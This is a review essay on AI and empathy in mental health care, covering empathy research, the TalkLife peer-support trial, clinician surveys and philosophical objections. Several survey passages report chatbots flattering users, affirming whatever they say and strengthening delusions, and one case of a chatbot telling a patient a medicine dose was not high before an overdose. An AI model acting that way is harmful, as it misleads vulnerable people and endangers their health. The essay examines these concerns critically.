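# AI and human empathy in healthcare: clinicians' objections to replacement and the case for assisting peer supporters

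## Empathy, psychotherapy and peer support: what the terms mean and what AI could do

Many psychotherapists and psychiatrists doubt that artificial intelligence (AI) could take over the part of mental health care that rests on empathy, roughly the capacity to understand what another person feels and respond with care. In *Human-AI Collaboration Enables More Empathic Conversations*, Sharma, Lin and colleagues (2022) acknowledge those doubts and claim only that AI can feasibly help untrained volunteers write more empathic replies in "relatively lower-risk settings", such as online services where people answer one another's posts about their troubles.

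Their evidence is a randomised trial with 300 users of one such service, TalkLife. How much such a trial bears on the dispute depends on what it measures. A system with no feelings might still write replies that make people feel understood, and people might feel understood without getting better. Whether AI has empathy, whether people feel understood by it and whether they recover are therefore separate questions.

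### What empathy consists of

Psychologists commonly divide empathy into components. *Considering the Role of Human Empathy in AI-Driven Therapy* (Rubin, Arnon and colleagues, 2024) distinguishes three: cognitive empathy, which is recognising and understanding what another person feels; emotional empathy, which is sharing the feeling while still knowing that it is the other person's; and motivational empathy, which is concern for the person and readiness to help. For example, a nurse uses cognitive empathy when he sees that a patient who has just been told she has cancer is silent from shock and not because she is calm. He feels emotional empathy if he shares some of her distress, and motivational empathy if his concern leads him to stay past the end of his shift and ring her sister.

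The components of empathy usually occur together. Nook and Zaki (2026), who call them mentalizing, affect sharing and empathic concern in *Empathy Regulation in Clinical Science*, cite a study that prompted people to report on their empathy during the day. About 75% of the moments involved all three components, and the rest involved only one or two. A good clinician doesn't always want more of each component. In exposure therapy, a client deliberately faces something they fear, and a therapist who takes on too much of the client's anxiety may start reassuring them, which defeats the purpose of the exercise. Nook and Zaki argue that the therapist should share less of the client's feeling in this case, but more in motivational interviewing, a style of counselling that helps people resolve mixed feelings about changing.

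Rubin and colleagues argue that AI can reasonably be credited with only the cognitive component of empathy. They expect software to recognise emotional states at least as well as people do, but hold that current AI neither shares feelings nor cares about anyone. Their argument concerns what happens inside the system, whereas most experiments measure the wording of a reply or the reader's reaction to it.

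Expressed empathy is the empathy that raters or a classifier (a program that scores text) finds in the words. Perceived empathy is how far the recipient feels understood and cared for. If a nurse says "I can see this has come as a shock", an observer might rate the sentence highly, while the patient, who has heard much the same from two other people that morning, feels treated as a routine case. Therapists' ratings of their own empathy can also differ from their clients' ratings. *Interpersonal Synchrony During a Client–Therapist Role‐Play Interaction* describes role-played sessions in which therapists rated their own empathy higher when the session focused on emotions than when it focused on solutions (58.4 against 56.3 on one scale), while their clients' ratings were nearly the same (58.4 against 58.2).

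Sharma and colleagues measured only expressed empathy. They explain that asking people in distress to rate the replies carries ethical risks, so they relied on other TalkLife users and a classifier. The choice is understandable, but it means their results reflect how outsiders judged the quality of the writing.

The therapeutic alliance is another concept in psychotherapy research that overlaps with empathy. It consists of the bond between client and therapist and their agreement on the goals and tasks of treatment. A client may find a therapist warm and still have a poor alliance with her if he wants to sleep better and she wants to talk about his father. Flückiger (2018) reports that, across more than 300 studies, a better alliance is associated with a better outcome in both internet-based and face-to-face therapy. Rubin and colleagues cite a study of a therapist-guided online programme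 in which the client's relationship with the programme predicted symptom relief, while the relationship with the therapist predicted whether the client kept going.

### Does a more empathic therapist get better results?

Clients of more empathic therapists tend to do better, though the link is moderate. Elliott, Bohart and colleagues (2018), in *Therapist empathy and client outcome*, pooled 82 independent samples with 6,138 clients and found a correlation of 0.28 between the therapist's empathy and the client's outcome (95% confidence interval 0.23 to 0.33). This means that differences in empathy are associated with about 8% of the variation in outcomes. Results varied considerably between studies, but the average was close to the 0.31 that Elliott, Bohart and colleagues (2011) had found across 59 samples. Ratings of empathy by clients, observers and therapists predicted outcome better than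 tests of empathic accuracy, which measure whether the therapist correctly worked out what the client was thinking or feeling. This gives reason to doubt that AI's skill at recognising emotions will be enough.

Such a correlation does not show that empathy makes people recover. Early improvement may instead raise empathy ratings, since a client who is starting to get better is pleasant to work with, warms to the therapist and rates her as more understanding. Other factors may also affect both empathy and recovery. For example, clients with milder problems and supportive families may be easier to understand and more likely to get well whoever treats them. Researchers can try to correct for such factors, but only for those they have measured.

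Better evidence comes from trials that train some practitioners in empathy and not others. *Improving Empathy in Healthcare Consultations* (Smith, Bishop and colleagues, 2020) examined seven such trials, mostly in physical medicine. The average benefit to patients was small, 0.18 of a standard deviation, and in two of the trials the empathic practitioners also spent more time with their patients, so empathy may not explain the whole benefit. *Clinical and cost-effectiveness of communication skills e-learning for primary care practitioners* (Bishop, Becque and colleagues, 2025) reports a larger trial, which randomised 53 general practices in England and Wales and followed 1,682 patients for six months. Practitioners who took a short online course in conveying empathy and realistic optimism felt more confident in doing so, and still did 34 weeks later, but their patients had no less pain than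 other patients and felt no better able to cope.

General practice is not psychotherapy, and a brief course may have changed the practitioners' confidence more than their behaviour. However, *Psychological treatments for early psychosis can be beneficial or harmful* applies instrumental variable analysis, a statistical method for removing the effect of hidden common causes, to patients receiving cognitive behavioural therapy or supportive counselling. It concludes that a good alliance causes improvement and that therapy with a poor one does harm. That result covers only one condition, and alliance is broader than empathy. Being understood probably helps people in therapy to some degree, but nobody has shown that making a helper sound more empathic will produce the benefit that the correlation suggests.

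A finding about empathic reflections bears directly on AI that edits sentences. These are remarks in which the therapist offers back an understanding of what the client has said, such as "so part of you wants to leave". *Empathic reflections by themselves are not effective* (Elliott, Bohart and colleagues, 2023) gathered 43 samples with 2,710 clients and found a correlation of at most 0.02 between the number of these remarks and how well therapy worked. Timing and adjustment appear to matter far more than the number of remarks. In a session the paper reproduces, a therapist guesses wrongly at what lies behind a client's feelings of failure. The client is silent, sighs, waits another 8.8 seconds and then says "no". A more alert therapist would have changed course at the sigh.

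Sharma and colleagues defend their reliance on expressed empathy by citing its strong correlation with good outcomes in psychotherapy. This defence is only partly sound. Rating a whole reply captures more than counting reflections does, and observers' ratings of therapists do predict outcome. But those observers were judging an ongoing relationship in which the therapist could notice a sigh, which someone answering a written post cannot do.

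### How peer support differs from psychotherapy

Peer support is help between equals, often people who have been through something similar. *National Model Standards for Peer Support Certification* (Awadalla, del Vecchio and colleagues, 2023), a US government document, adopts the description "offering and receiving help, based on shared understanding, respect and mutual empowerment". The term covers very different arrangements. *Peer supporters' mental health and emotional wellbeing needs* separates informal support, which has no link to any organisation, from volunteering or working in peer-led programmes and from paid work in ordinary health services. The US standards concern people with a recognised role, and 49 of the 50 states run or endorse certification for them. A TalkLife user who answers a stranger's post is closer to the informal end, although an organisation runs the platform.

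A psychotherapist has long professional training and aims to treat a problem, usually over a series of sessions with the same client. The therapist also has legal duties to that client, including confidentiality. Miner, Shah and colleagues (2019), in *Key Considerations for Incorporating Conversational AI in Psychotherapy*, note that a US clinician who shares identifiable information without permission can face fines, loss of licence or prison. But clinicians must sometimes break confidentiality. In the Tarasoff case, a University of California therapist did not tell a woman that his patient had talked about killing her. The patient killed her, her family sued, and the case established a duty to warn people whom a patient may harm.

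Peer supporters aim to keep someone company through a difficulty and perhaps to pass on what helped them, and people who ask for help may later give it to others. Their training varies widely. According to *Helping the Helper* (Hsu, Shah and colleagues, 2025), most online peer-support groups offer very brief training or none, and supporters often have no systematic way to get guidance, especially during a conversation. Exceptions include SAHAR, an Israeli suicide-prevention service that trains its online counsellors in person for weeks, and 7 Cups, a large chat service that teaches its volunteers active listening. By July 2024, 7 Cups had more than 429,000 trained volunteers.

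Peer support can improve both psychiatric symptoms and people's own sense of recovery, according to a meta-analysis of 28 randomised trials cited in *From Social Network to Peer Support Network* (Rayland and Andrews, 2023). The evidence for online peer support is weaker. In a review covering adolescents and young adults, only two of six studies showed a benefit. Users have also reported unhelpful exchanges and distress at reading about other people's experiences.

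A typical exchange on TalkLife is short. The support seeker, the person asking for help, writes a post. A peer supporter, usually a stranger, later finds it and types a reply into an empty text box. The two may never write to each other again. Filters hide some distressing material, but no supervisor reads the reply before it goes out. Sharma and colleagues say that highly empathic conversations are rare on such platforms, and they attribute this more to a lack of training than to a lack of goodwill.

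### What AI could do with one message

Miner and colleagues set out four ways of combining people and AI in psychotherapy: humans only; human delivered, AI informed; AI delivered, human supervised; and AI only. The scheme needs some changes to fit peer support. In its "AI informed" category, software listens to a session and reports symptoms or techniques to the clinician or patient, but newer tools also suggest what to say. The scheme also has no separate category for AI that trains people beforehand. The table extends the scheme and applies it to a support seeker who writes "My job is becoming more and more stressful".

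| Role of AI | Nearest category in Miner and colleagues | Who answers the message |
|---|---|---|
| None | Humans only | A peer supporter, unaided |
| AI coaching | Human delivered, AI informed | A peer supporter who has practised with AI feedback |
| Assistance | Human delivered, AI informed | A peer supporter, who may use wording from AI |
| Supervised AI | AI delivered, human supervised | AI, while a person screens users or monitors the chats |
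| Replacement | AI only | AI |

Without AI, the supporter might write, "Don't worry! I'm there for you." The reply is kind, but the supporter is telling the seeker not to feel what she has just said she feels.

AI coaching trains supporters before they talk to someone seeking help. CARE, the tool that Hsu and colleagues built for 7 Cups volunteers, runs alongside a practice chat. If the person playing the seeker complained of a stressful job, CARE would indicate which counselling strategy fits and offer up to three example replies, which the volunteer could use, edit or ignore. In a later conversation with a real seeker, the volunteer would rely on what they had learned, without help from CARE.

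Assistance happens while the supporter is writing to a real person. HAILEY, the system in the TalkLife trial, shows a prompt above the text box offering help. In Sharma and colleagues' example, which uses this same message, the system suggests replacing "Don't worry!" with "It must be a real struggle!" and adding "Have you tried talking to your boss?" at the end. The supporter can accept either change with a click, rewrite it or leave the reply alone. The replacement acknowledges the seeker's feeling, but the added question is advice, and she may well have talked to her boss already. Accepting the better sentence doesn't mean that the supporter now feels or understands more than before. It may prompt a second look at the post, or it may just be a quick way to finish.

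When a clinician supervises the AI, it writes to the seeker directly. The clinician might decide beforehand who may use it, or might watch the conversations and step in if someone who came about stress at work turned out to have thoughts of suicide. The protection this gives depends on how many conversations one person has to watch. Miner and colleagues therefore expect supervised AI to offer better access to care than human therapists can, but they also expect a limit on how far the service can grow.

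Replacing the human supporter with AI removes that limit, but it also removes human contact. The seeker might get "That sounds exhausting. What has changed at work?" within seconds, at any hour, and could continue for as long as she liked. That reply plainly expresses empathy better than "Don't worry!" Yet Miner and colleagues list the clinician–patient relationship as nonexistent under "AI only", while also citing users who reported a sense of alliance with a conversational program.

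## What clinicians and patients say in surveys and interviews

### Psychiatrists' forecasts

Few psychiatrists expect AI to replace them in empathic care. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Psychiatry*, Doraiswamy, Blease and Bodner (2019) surveyed 791 psychiatrists in 22 countries through Sermo, an online network for verified doctors. They asked how likely it was that future technology would fully replace doctors in each of ten parts of a psychiatrist's job, doing it at least as well as the average psychiatrist. Only 17% thought this likely for empathic care, and 53% chose "extremely unlikely", the lowest of six options. For record-keeping, 75% thought it likely. Just 3.8% expected technology to make their jobs obsolete within 25 years, while 47% expected it to change them substantially.

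Respondents could also add comments. One wrote that AI "will remain a thing, not a person", and another that its lack of humanity would jeopardise therapy. Others pointed out that a machine doesn't get tired or moody, and that patients might answer it more truthfully. A companion paper with the same main title, *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Psychiatry* (2019), analyses the comments. The psychiatrists were overwhelmingly sceptical that technology could fully replace human empathy, but many expected to share clinical decisions with it and hoped that it would cut costs and widen access to care. They wrote little about ethics or regulation, which the paper calls worrying.

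Sharma and colleagues cite this survey when they acknowledge that psychotherapists are sceptical of AI's empathy. But its respondents were psychiatrists, medical doctors who may or may not practise psychotherapy, and they answered more than three years before the release of ChatGPT. The question was about future technology, so their answers still have some relevance. However, people base forecasts on what they have seen, and in 2019 most mental health chatbots still followed fixed rules or templates.

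The survey question is also ambiguous. A psychiatrist might think AI unlikely to provide empathic care because a machine feels nothing, because patients wouldn't feel understood by it, or because they would feel understood and still not get better. The responses don't show which of these the 83% had in mind.

Doctors surveyed more recently have given similar answers about empathy, at least in Saudi Arabia. Alsalman (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence in Mental Health Care*, asked psychiatrists and family doctors there about the same ten tasks in late 2025. The table shows, for seven of these tasks, the share who thought AI was likely to replace clinicians.

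| Task | Doraiswamy and colleagues, 2019 | Alsalman, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Keeping records | 75% | 79% |
| Reaching a diagnosis | 54% | 58% |
| Detecting suicidal thoughts | 48% | 8% |
| Planning treatment | 47% | 48% |
| Detecting homicidal thoughts | 42% | 30% |
| Examining a patient's mental state | 33% | 40% |
| Providing empathic care | 17% | 24% |

The rise from 17% to 24% for empathic care may be due to chance. Alsalman's survey needed at least 384 respondents and got 100, only 34 of them psychiatrists, so the margin of error on the 24% figure extends from roughly 16% to 32%. The striking 8% figure for suicidal thoughts partly reflects where the line between "likely" and "unlikely" falls. On the six-point scale, the Saudi doctors' average ratings for suicidal and homicidal thoughts were almost the same (2.73 and 2.82).

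Saudi doctors also seem more optimistic about AI in general, since 64% said that its benefits outweigh its risks, compared with 36% in 2019. But they had to answer yes or no, while the earlier survey included an "uncertain" option, which 40% chose. Doctors who already used AI tools thought replacement was more likely than those who did not. Alsalman suggests that experience makes doctors more realistic about what AI can do. An equally plausible explanation is that doctors who think highly of AI are more willing to try it.

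### Why therapists object

*Generative artificial intelligence in psychotherapy* (Blease, Hagström and colleagues, 2026) analysed the reasons that therapists themselves give. Between January and March 2026, 766 professionals who provide psychotherapy completed an online survey. They came from 30 countries and included psychologists, counsellors, psychiatrists and social workers. The survey ended with an invitation to add "1–2 brief comments", and 354 respondents from 25 countries did. Many wrote much more than that, and the comments totalled about 16,000 words.

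Two researchers sorted the comments into four themes: the therapeutic relationship comes first, AI is useful for some tasks around therapy, AI may harm patients and practitioners, and training and regulation lag behind its use. The commenters were older than those who did not comment (a median of 51 years against 44), but more than half had used AI in their clinical work.

The most prominent objection was that therapy works through the presence of another person, and variants of "AI will never replace human connection" appeared repeatedly. A work group of the Society for the Advancement of Psychotherapy, an American professional body, similarly observes that even a model with a complete record of what a patient has said has "nothing at stake" in the outcome. A human therapist does have something at stake. If a client admits that he has been lying to her for months, she may feel hurt or doubt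 her own work, and this is partly why her willingness to continue with him means something. Philosophers have built arguments on this difference, but whether clients need such a person to recover is an empirical question that therapists' conviction cannot settle, however widely shared.

Some respondents said that therapy changes people through processes that are bodily and partly unconscious. Psychodynamic therapists, who explore feelings and patterns outside the client's awareness, were especially emphatic. In transference, a client directs feelings from an earlier relationship at the therapist. For example, a man whose father mocked him for crying may expect his therapist to despise him when he cries, and that expectation may weaken when she doesn't. In countertransference, the therapist has feelings about the client, such as boredom or a wish to rescue him, which she may treat as clues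 to how other people respond to him.

Blease and colleagues reply that newer AI systems process images and sound as well as text, and can therefore detect more of what two people communicate. This is a fair answer to the point about tone and posture, but the software still has no countertransference to notice. The objection is also weaker in online peer support, where the volunteer can't see or hear the writer either.

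Other respondents called what AI offers a pseudo-relationship, which looks like a relationship but lacks whatever makes one meaningful. Several complained that chatbots tend to affirm whatever the user says. *Mapping Practice-Based Signals of Generative AI in Psychiatric Care* (Kim, An and colleagues, 2026) analysed written answers from 311 psychiatrists in South Korea and found the same complaint. The psychiatrists valued that chatbots don't tire or judge, because this lets patients admit to things they are ashamed of. But they worried that patients would hear only what they wanted to hear, and that a chatbot would strengthen delusions that a therapist would question.

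Blease and colleagues think that the objection that chatbots offer only a pseudo-relationship may miss the point. People readily treat a chatbot as if it were a person, and they are drawn to it because it is easy to talk to, whatever it really is. This explains why people use chatbots, but it doesn't resolve the therapists' worry about whether a relationship that seldom contradicts people is good for them.

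### Dependency

Dependency was another common fear, especially for clients who are isolated, have a personality disorder or find close relationships difficult. Several of the therapists who commented blamed chatbots for delays in seeking help, and one blamed a hospital admission partly on a client's reliance on AI. A psychiatrist in Türkiye interviewed for *Ethical evaluation of AI-supported mental health applications* (Deveci and Ekmekci, 2026) said that some patients might feel safer with AI at first, but that without human connection it could become "another form of loneliness".

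The Korean psychiatrists had seen patients helped as well as harmed. One patient took an overdose after ChatGPT said the dose of a medicine was not high. Another, who was having suicidal thoughts, got a crisis line's number from a chatbot and then received help. A third had rarely confided in anyone, but began to speak more openly in treatment after practising with a chatbot. One psychiatrist noticed that patients talked to ChatGPT more whenever they relapsed, and wondered whether this could be a warning sign. Heavy use may be a symptom of the relapse rather than its cause, and a doctor who sees the patient once a month would struggle to tell which.

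Psychologists in the United States also report both benefits and harms. The American Psychological Association's *Psychologists say patients are turning to chatbots as mental health professionals* reports an April 2026 survey of 1,242 psychologists. Among those whose patients had ongoing conversations with chatbots, 68% said that patients felt supported or validated, and 41% said that patients used chatbots to reinforce healthy ways of coping. In the same group, 36% said that patients were becoming dependent to some degree, and 15% said that patients were developing distorted thinking or delusions. These are percentages of psychologists, so they don't show how many patients were affected.

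### Deskilling and lost training

Some of the therapists whom Blease and colleagues surveyed feared that if they routinely handed work to AI, they might lose the habits of clinical reasoning and reflection on which therapy depends. For example, when a therapist works out why a client's panic attacks began and what keeps them going, the effort helps her understand him. If ChatGPT drafts the explanation, she may accept a plausible account that she would not have reached herself, and she may find the task harder the next time she has to do it alone.

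The loss could be greater for beginners, who would not acquire a skill their seniors once had. Deveci and Ekmekci's interviewees expected health services under financial pressure to rely on AI, especially for patients with mild or moderate problems. If trainees learn by treating such patients, they would have fewer to learn from. Volunteer peer supporters who accept ready-made sentences may likewise never learn to write their own.

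AI may also give trainees more practice than they have now. For *Psychotherapists' Trust, Distrust, and Generative AI Practices in Psychotherapy*, Kuang, Pope and Zhang (2026) interviewed 18 American therapists, some of whom used AI to create simulated clients for training. Those who did found the simulated clients more realistic and varied than the usual role-play with classmates. None of these studies measured therapists' skills before and after they started using AI, so deskilling remains a forecast. It is plausible where AI does the thinking for people, but less so where it gives them something to practise on.

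### What therapists already use AI for

Most of the therapists who commented accepted some use of AI in their work. They accepted it for writing notes and reports and for preparing worksheets and other client materials, and a smaller group accepted it for thinking through anonymised cases. Some said that automatic note-taking let them focus on the client instead of the notebook, which would mean that AI indirectly helps human empathy. Confidentiality was their most common practical concern, and it had led several to limit or stop their use of software that listens to sessions.

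*Generative AI Adoption in Psychotherapy Practice Among Mental Health Professionals* (Blease, Hagström and colleagues, 2026) reports what the same 766 people said about their use of AI. Of these, 418 (54.6%) had deliberately used it in their psychotherapy practice at least once. The most common purposes were treatment planning, which 175 people selected (about 4 in 10 users, or 23% of the whole sample), and administrative tasks, which 173 selected. About a third of users had used it to reflect on their work or for supervision, in which a therapist normally discusses cases with a more experienced colleague. Yet 81% of all respondents had received no professional training in AI during the previous year.

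Blease and colleagues suggest that therapists seldom mentioned treatment planning in their comments because it feels professionally borderline and they would rather not disclose it. They may be right, but "treatment planning" covers a wide range of activities. One of Kuang and colleagues' interviewees reported using AI most for "wording a treatment plan goal", which is closer to editing than to deciding how to treat someone. The survey did not distinguish between these uses, or between a therapist who tried ChatGPT once and one who consults it about every client.

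In the interviews by Kuang and colleagues, therapists trusted AI as long as they kept a "hand on the wheel", meaning that they wrote the instructions, checked the output and could delete it. Their trust rested much more on their own judgement than on the software. They stopped trusting AI when it became involved in important clinical decisions or threatened to come between them and the client.

This condition complicates the case for helping peer supporters. On TalkLife, a person also decides what to send, but a volunteer who struggles to write an empathic reply may also struggle to recognise a bad suggestion. Therapists who accept AI under their own supervision do not necessarily endorse its use by people without their training.

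Not everyone is confident that AI will remain an assistant. One of the psychiatrists in Türkiye said that many patients can't afford regular therapy, so "something introduced as support could slowly take the place of real human care". Another said it was unclear who would be responsible when something went wrong. Deveci and Ekmekci interviewed only five psychiatrists, found through personal recommendations, so their study can't show how common these views are. But the argument about cost doesn't depend on how many people hold it. A service that saves money by having AI draft replies could save more by removing the person who approves them.

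### Compared to what?

Blease and colleagues call their respondents' claim that human presence is irreplaceable a professional assumption, not an established fact. They also criticize the therapists for largely ignoring what AI should be compared to. A person who can't get therapy has to choose between AI and nothing, and some reviews suggest that chatbots can reduce symptoms of depression and anxiety. Few respondents mentioned that conventional therapy can also do harm. People whose income depends on therapy also have a reason to believe that nothing can replace it, and Blease and colleagues say they cannot tell from their data whether the objections come from concern for patients or from self-interest.

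The "compared to what" reply is strong for people who would otherwise get no help. It is weaker for people who would have seen a therapist if a chatbot had not made it seem unnecessary, and the reports of delayed treatment suggest that such people exist. The argument depends heavily on how many people are in each group, which a survey of therapists can't establish.

It is also a little unfair to blame the respondents for not making the comparison, because they were only asked for "any comments about this topic or the survey", not what people without access to therapy should do. Many clinicians take that question seriously when asked about it. In the American Psychological Association's survey, 40% of psychologists were optimistic that chatbots would be able to help patients when no professional was available, although 94% said that current chatbots can't treat conditions with enough nuance.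 One Korean psychiatrist described chatbots as "entry points for those who cannot access treatment".

Therapists may have a financial interest in saying that AI can't replace them, which is a reason to check the claim but doesn't make it false. Companies that sell chatbots and researchers who build tools for volunteers could be suspected of self-interest too.

The comparison is different again for TalkLife, where someone who posts would otherwise get an unaided reply from an untrained stranger, or perhaps no reply. AI falls short of a good therapist, but that is little evidence about whether it could improve on what TalkLife users get now.

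### How much weight the surveys can bear

Blease and colleagues surveyed a convenience sample of therapists, people they could easily reach through professional associations, mailing lists and colleagues who passed the link on. Just over half of the respondents worked in Germany, and 98% worked in high-income countries. People with strong feelings about AI were probably more likely to take part, and those with the strongest feelings more likely to write a comment. The 54.6% of respondents who had used AI is therefore not a reliable estimate of the share of therapists worldwide who have done so.

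Random sampling solves only part of this problem. The American Psychological Association sent invitations to a random sample of more than 22,000 psychologists but reported a completion rate of 6.3%. Doraiswamy and colleagues randomly sampled psychiatrists who had already chosen to join Sermo, an online network, and only one of the 791 respondents practised in India.

Results also vary with who answers. The American Counseling Association's *New Survey Reveals Professional Counselors Concerns About Consumers Use of AI* (2026) reports that nearly 71% of more than 770 counsellors expect AI to make people's mental health worse overall. In the American Psychiatric Association's *Survey of APA Members Reveals Optimism, Concern About Use of AI* (2026), 50% of more than 2,000 psychiatrists expected the same. Of these psychiatrists, 40% called treatment that uses AI riskier than traditional methods,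 while 38% said it would make professionals more effective. *Understanding psychiatrist readiness for AI*, which draws on 134 psychiatrists in China, describes their trust in AI as generally positive.

Doubts about AI extend beyond older clinicians nearing retirement. PsyPost's *Psychologists warn of a sycophancy trap* reports that, in the survey of American psychologists, those who had earned their doctorate within the past ten years were less likely than their seniors to think that chatbots could be used safely in clinical settings. Younger therapists in Blease and colleagues' sample were more likely to have used AI, but using it to write up notes is evidently different from trusting it with a patient.

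Surveys like these are better at showing which objections clinicians have than how many clinicians have them. Therapists in Germany, South Korea, Türkiye and the United States, answering different questions, said that AI lacks something essential to a therapeutic relationship, so the objection is not limited to one country or profession. Clinicians can also give useful accounts of what has happened to their own patients, but they know much less about people who talk to a chatbot and never make an appointment, whether those people feel better or get worse. A larger or more representative survey would give a better estimate of professional opinion, but it would not make that opinion more likely to be correct.

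### What patients and chatbot users prefer

Patients who already see a psychiatrist tend to prefer psychiatrists to ChatGPT. Arbanas, Badurina and colleagues (2026), in *AI in Psychiatry*, surveyed 121 outpatients, about a third of whom had schizophrenia or a related disorder, at two institutions in Croatia and in Bosnia and Herzegovina. Their average satisfaction was 4.67 out of 5 with psychiatrists, 3.94 with pharmacists and 3.66 with ChatGPT. They liked the chatbot's availability and instant answers, and named the lack of personal contact as its main disadvantage. One said it "is not a real human being, has no emotions, and cannot provide contact".

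These patients were still seeing a psychiatrist, so their preference is hardly surprising. Those who had disliked their psychiatrist and left were not at the clinic to answer. ChatGPT's score is more informative than the ranking. It is well above the middle of the scale, even among seriously ill people who were receiving human care.

*A bridge, not a destination* (Shekhar and Mitonga-Monga, 2026) studied 7,949 comments from the wider public under ten YouTube videos about AI and mental health. Software that scores the emotional tone of words classed 58% of the comments as positive and 25% as negative. The researchers then read a selection of the comments with the most engagement. People valued AI as a stopgap where human care was missing, because it was cheap, immediate and a low-risk place to confide. They also found it too ready to agree with them, doubted that it could reproduce a real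 encounter with a therapist, and worried about isolation and about how companies would use the things people told it.

Many of these objections are the same as the therapists', which is some evidence against the idea that therapists object only to protect their jobs. But the evidence is limited, because we don't know how much experience the commenters had with chatbots, and some may have been therapists themselves. Comments scored as positive may also have been praising the commenter's own therapist rather than AI.

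People's behavior may reveal more than which helper they prefer in principle. Blease and colleagues cite a British survey in which about one in three adults had used AI for emotional support, and two in three of those said it had helped. A person can believe a therapist would be better and still talk to a chatbot at three in the morning or during months on a waiting list. The outpatients and the YouTube commenters were mostly comparing a chatbot with a professional. Neither study collected evidence on how they would feel about a message another person had written with AI's help.

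## Arguments that AI cannot or should not provide empathy

Therapists have little room in surveys to explain what AI lacks or why patients need it, but philosophers and psychologists have tried to explain both at greater length. In *Exploring the Ethical Challenges of Conversational AI in Mental Health Care*, Rahsepar Meadi, Sillekens and colleagues (2025) reviewed 101 articles on the ethics of AI in the therapist's role. Of these, 29 discussed empathy or humanness and 24 discussed deception, while 62 discussed privacy.

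### The "in principle" argument

Montemayor, Halpern and Fairweather (2021), in *In principle obstacles for empathic AI*, conclude that empathic AI is "impossible, immoral, or both". They object to AI taking over the empathic part of care from doctors, nurses and therapists, and they believe that no improvement in design or computing power could make this work. They don't object to AI in diagnosis, and they accept that it may become good at recognising emotions.

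They use "clinical empathy" to mean imagining, with one's own emotions as a guide, what a particular moment or period is like for a particular patient. This is different from imagining how one would feel in the patient's place. A nurse who would be glad to get an operation over with may be looking after a violinist who is terrified for her hand, and he has to follow her feelings instead of his own. He can't simply decide to share her fear, but he can decide to pay attention to her. That often leads him to feel some of her fear, which helps him imagine her situation.

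Montemayor and colleagues credit this kind of empathy with three clinical benefits. First, patients disclose more. A patient may say anxiously that a headache "just kept coming back", and wait to see whether the doctor notices the anxiety before explaining the reason for it. Second, patients are more likely to follow treatment. They disregard about half of medical recommendations, and the best predictor of whether they comply is trust, which depends heavily on whether the doctor seems genuinely worried when a patient describes something worrying. Third, empathy helps people cope with bad news. Cancer patients who felt that their doctor empathised with them when discussing the diagnosis sought treatment and support groups more actively than those who did not.

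The argument that AI can't provide such empathy runs roughly as follows:

1. Clinical empathy is emotion-guided imagining of what one person's situation is like for that person.
2. This imagining requires attention to what matters in the person's situation, and a motive to help must direct that attention.
3. Without such a motive, a response that suits the patient does so only by accident.
4. AI has no motive to help, because it lacks the autonomy and agency that such a motive requires.
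5. Therefore AI cannot empathise with patients, and can at best "care" for them by accident.

Montemayor and colleagues reject the idea that an imitation of empathy would do just as well. They define this imitation, which they call "empathy*", as behaviour that resembles empathy and has similar results but has no shared feeling behind it. They argue that even an imitation would need attention aimed at helping in order to pick out what the patient needs.

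The third premise is the weakest, because "by accident" can mean either "without a motive" or "unreliably". A smoke alarm has no motive, but it doesn't sound by accident when there is smoke, because engineers designed it to do so. Developers can likewise train a chatbot to respond helpfully to distress, and its success will then not be an accident, even if it has no motive.

The premise would be stronger if it focused on cases where pleasing people doesn't help them. Suppose a man with obsessive-compulsive disorder asks for the tenth time that evening whether he has locked his door. Reassurance would please him but reinforce the disorder, so a therapist who wants him to recover will decline to give it. A chatbot trained to win users' approval may well reassure him again. But this is an objection to a particular way of training AI, and it doesn't show that every AI must fail.

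The fourth premise is harder to assess. Montemayor and colleagues base it on motivation rather than on AI's lack of consciousness. They say a person can give empathy without any special conscious feeling, as long as they follow the patient's emotional shifts attentively. In their view, even a conscious machine made of chips would fail because it would lack the right motivation, which they describe as essentially social and emotional. They give little argument for this, and it is hard to reconcile with their earlier claim that empathic attention depends on biological experience. If following the patient's emotional shifts matters most, software that does this well has a better claim to empathy than they allow.

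They also argue that AI can only work out what people feel by inference, matching their outward signs to its own internal states. Drawing on the philosopher Ludwig Wittgenstein, they point out that people don't understand one another this way. For example, we don't work out that a friend with a drooping head is sad by first noticing that our own head droops when we are sad.

This is a poor description of large language models. These systems, which underlie ChatGPT and similar chatbots, learn from enormous quantities of human writing. The psychologist Mark Thornton, whose *Reframing the Performance and Ethics of Empathic AI* appeared in 2026, compares their replies to the "wisdom of the crowd", the tendency for an average of many guesses to beat most individual guesses. "We are not getting AI empathy", he said in the Association for Psychological Science's *Seeking Empathy in the Age of AI*,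 but "a synthesis of human empathy". Thornton agrees that the machine doesn't empathise, but he doesn't describe it as reasoning from its own internal states.

### What the clinical benefits depend on

Montemayor and colleagues write that the three benefits "require that the recipient of empathy feel empathized with". Experiments can therefore test an important part of their case. The studies they cite compare patients who found their doctors more empathic with patients who found them less so. Suppose a doctor feels nothing for her patient but still looks up from the screen, slows down and asks about the headache. The patient may well tell her what he is afraid of. If he would tell a convincing machine too, then disclosure doesn't depend on what the listener feels.

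Some evidence suggests that people disclose more to a virtual agent than to a person. *In praise of empathic AI* (Inzlicht, Cameron and colleagues, 2024) cites research in which they did so because they worried less about judgement, and *Is AI the Future of Mental Healthcare?* (Minerva and Giubilini, 2023) reports that soldiers were more open about post-traumatic stress with a virtual interviewer. But a listener who can't judge may be ideal for a soldier admitting something shameful and still be of little use to the man with the headache, who hints at a fear and hopes that someone will notice.

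The evidence seems to support Montemayor and colleagues more strongly on the second benefit, sticking to treatment, because the bond with the human therapist predicted persistence in the online programme that Rubin and colleagues describe. But that is only one study, and the programme was not a modern chatbot. Montemayor and colleagues offer no comparison with AI for the third benefit, coping with bad news.

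Their "in principle" argument therefore contains two claims. The first is that the word "empathy" applies only to a being with a motive to help. No trial could refute this claim, but we can't infer from it whether patients get better. The second is that patients won't get the benefits of empathy from AI, and researchers can test this as they test any other treatment. Montemayor and colleagues themselves say that the benefits of AI feedback on emotions need empirical research.

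### Deception and lowered expectations

Even if an imitation of empathy brought all three benefits, Montemayor and colleagues would still object on moral grounds. A machine that seems to care triggers brain responses that normally serve our dealings with other living beings. They therefore call simulated empathy "the opposite of empathy", because it manipulates and misleads the person receiving it. They also compare it to the behaviour of psychopaths, who can be very good at recognising feelings but lack the remorse that goes with sharing them. A philosopher draws the same parallel in *Empathetic AI has more to do with psychopathy than emotional intelligence* (The Conversation, 2024).

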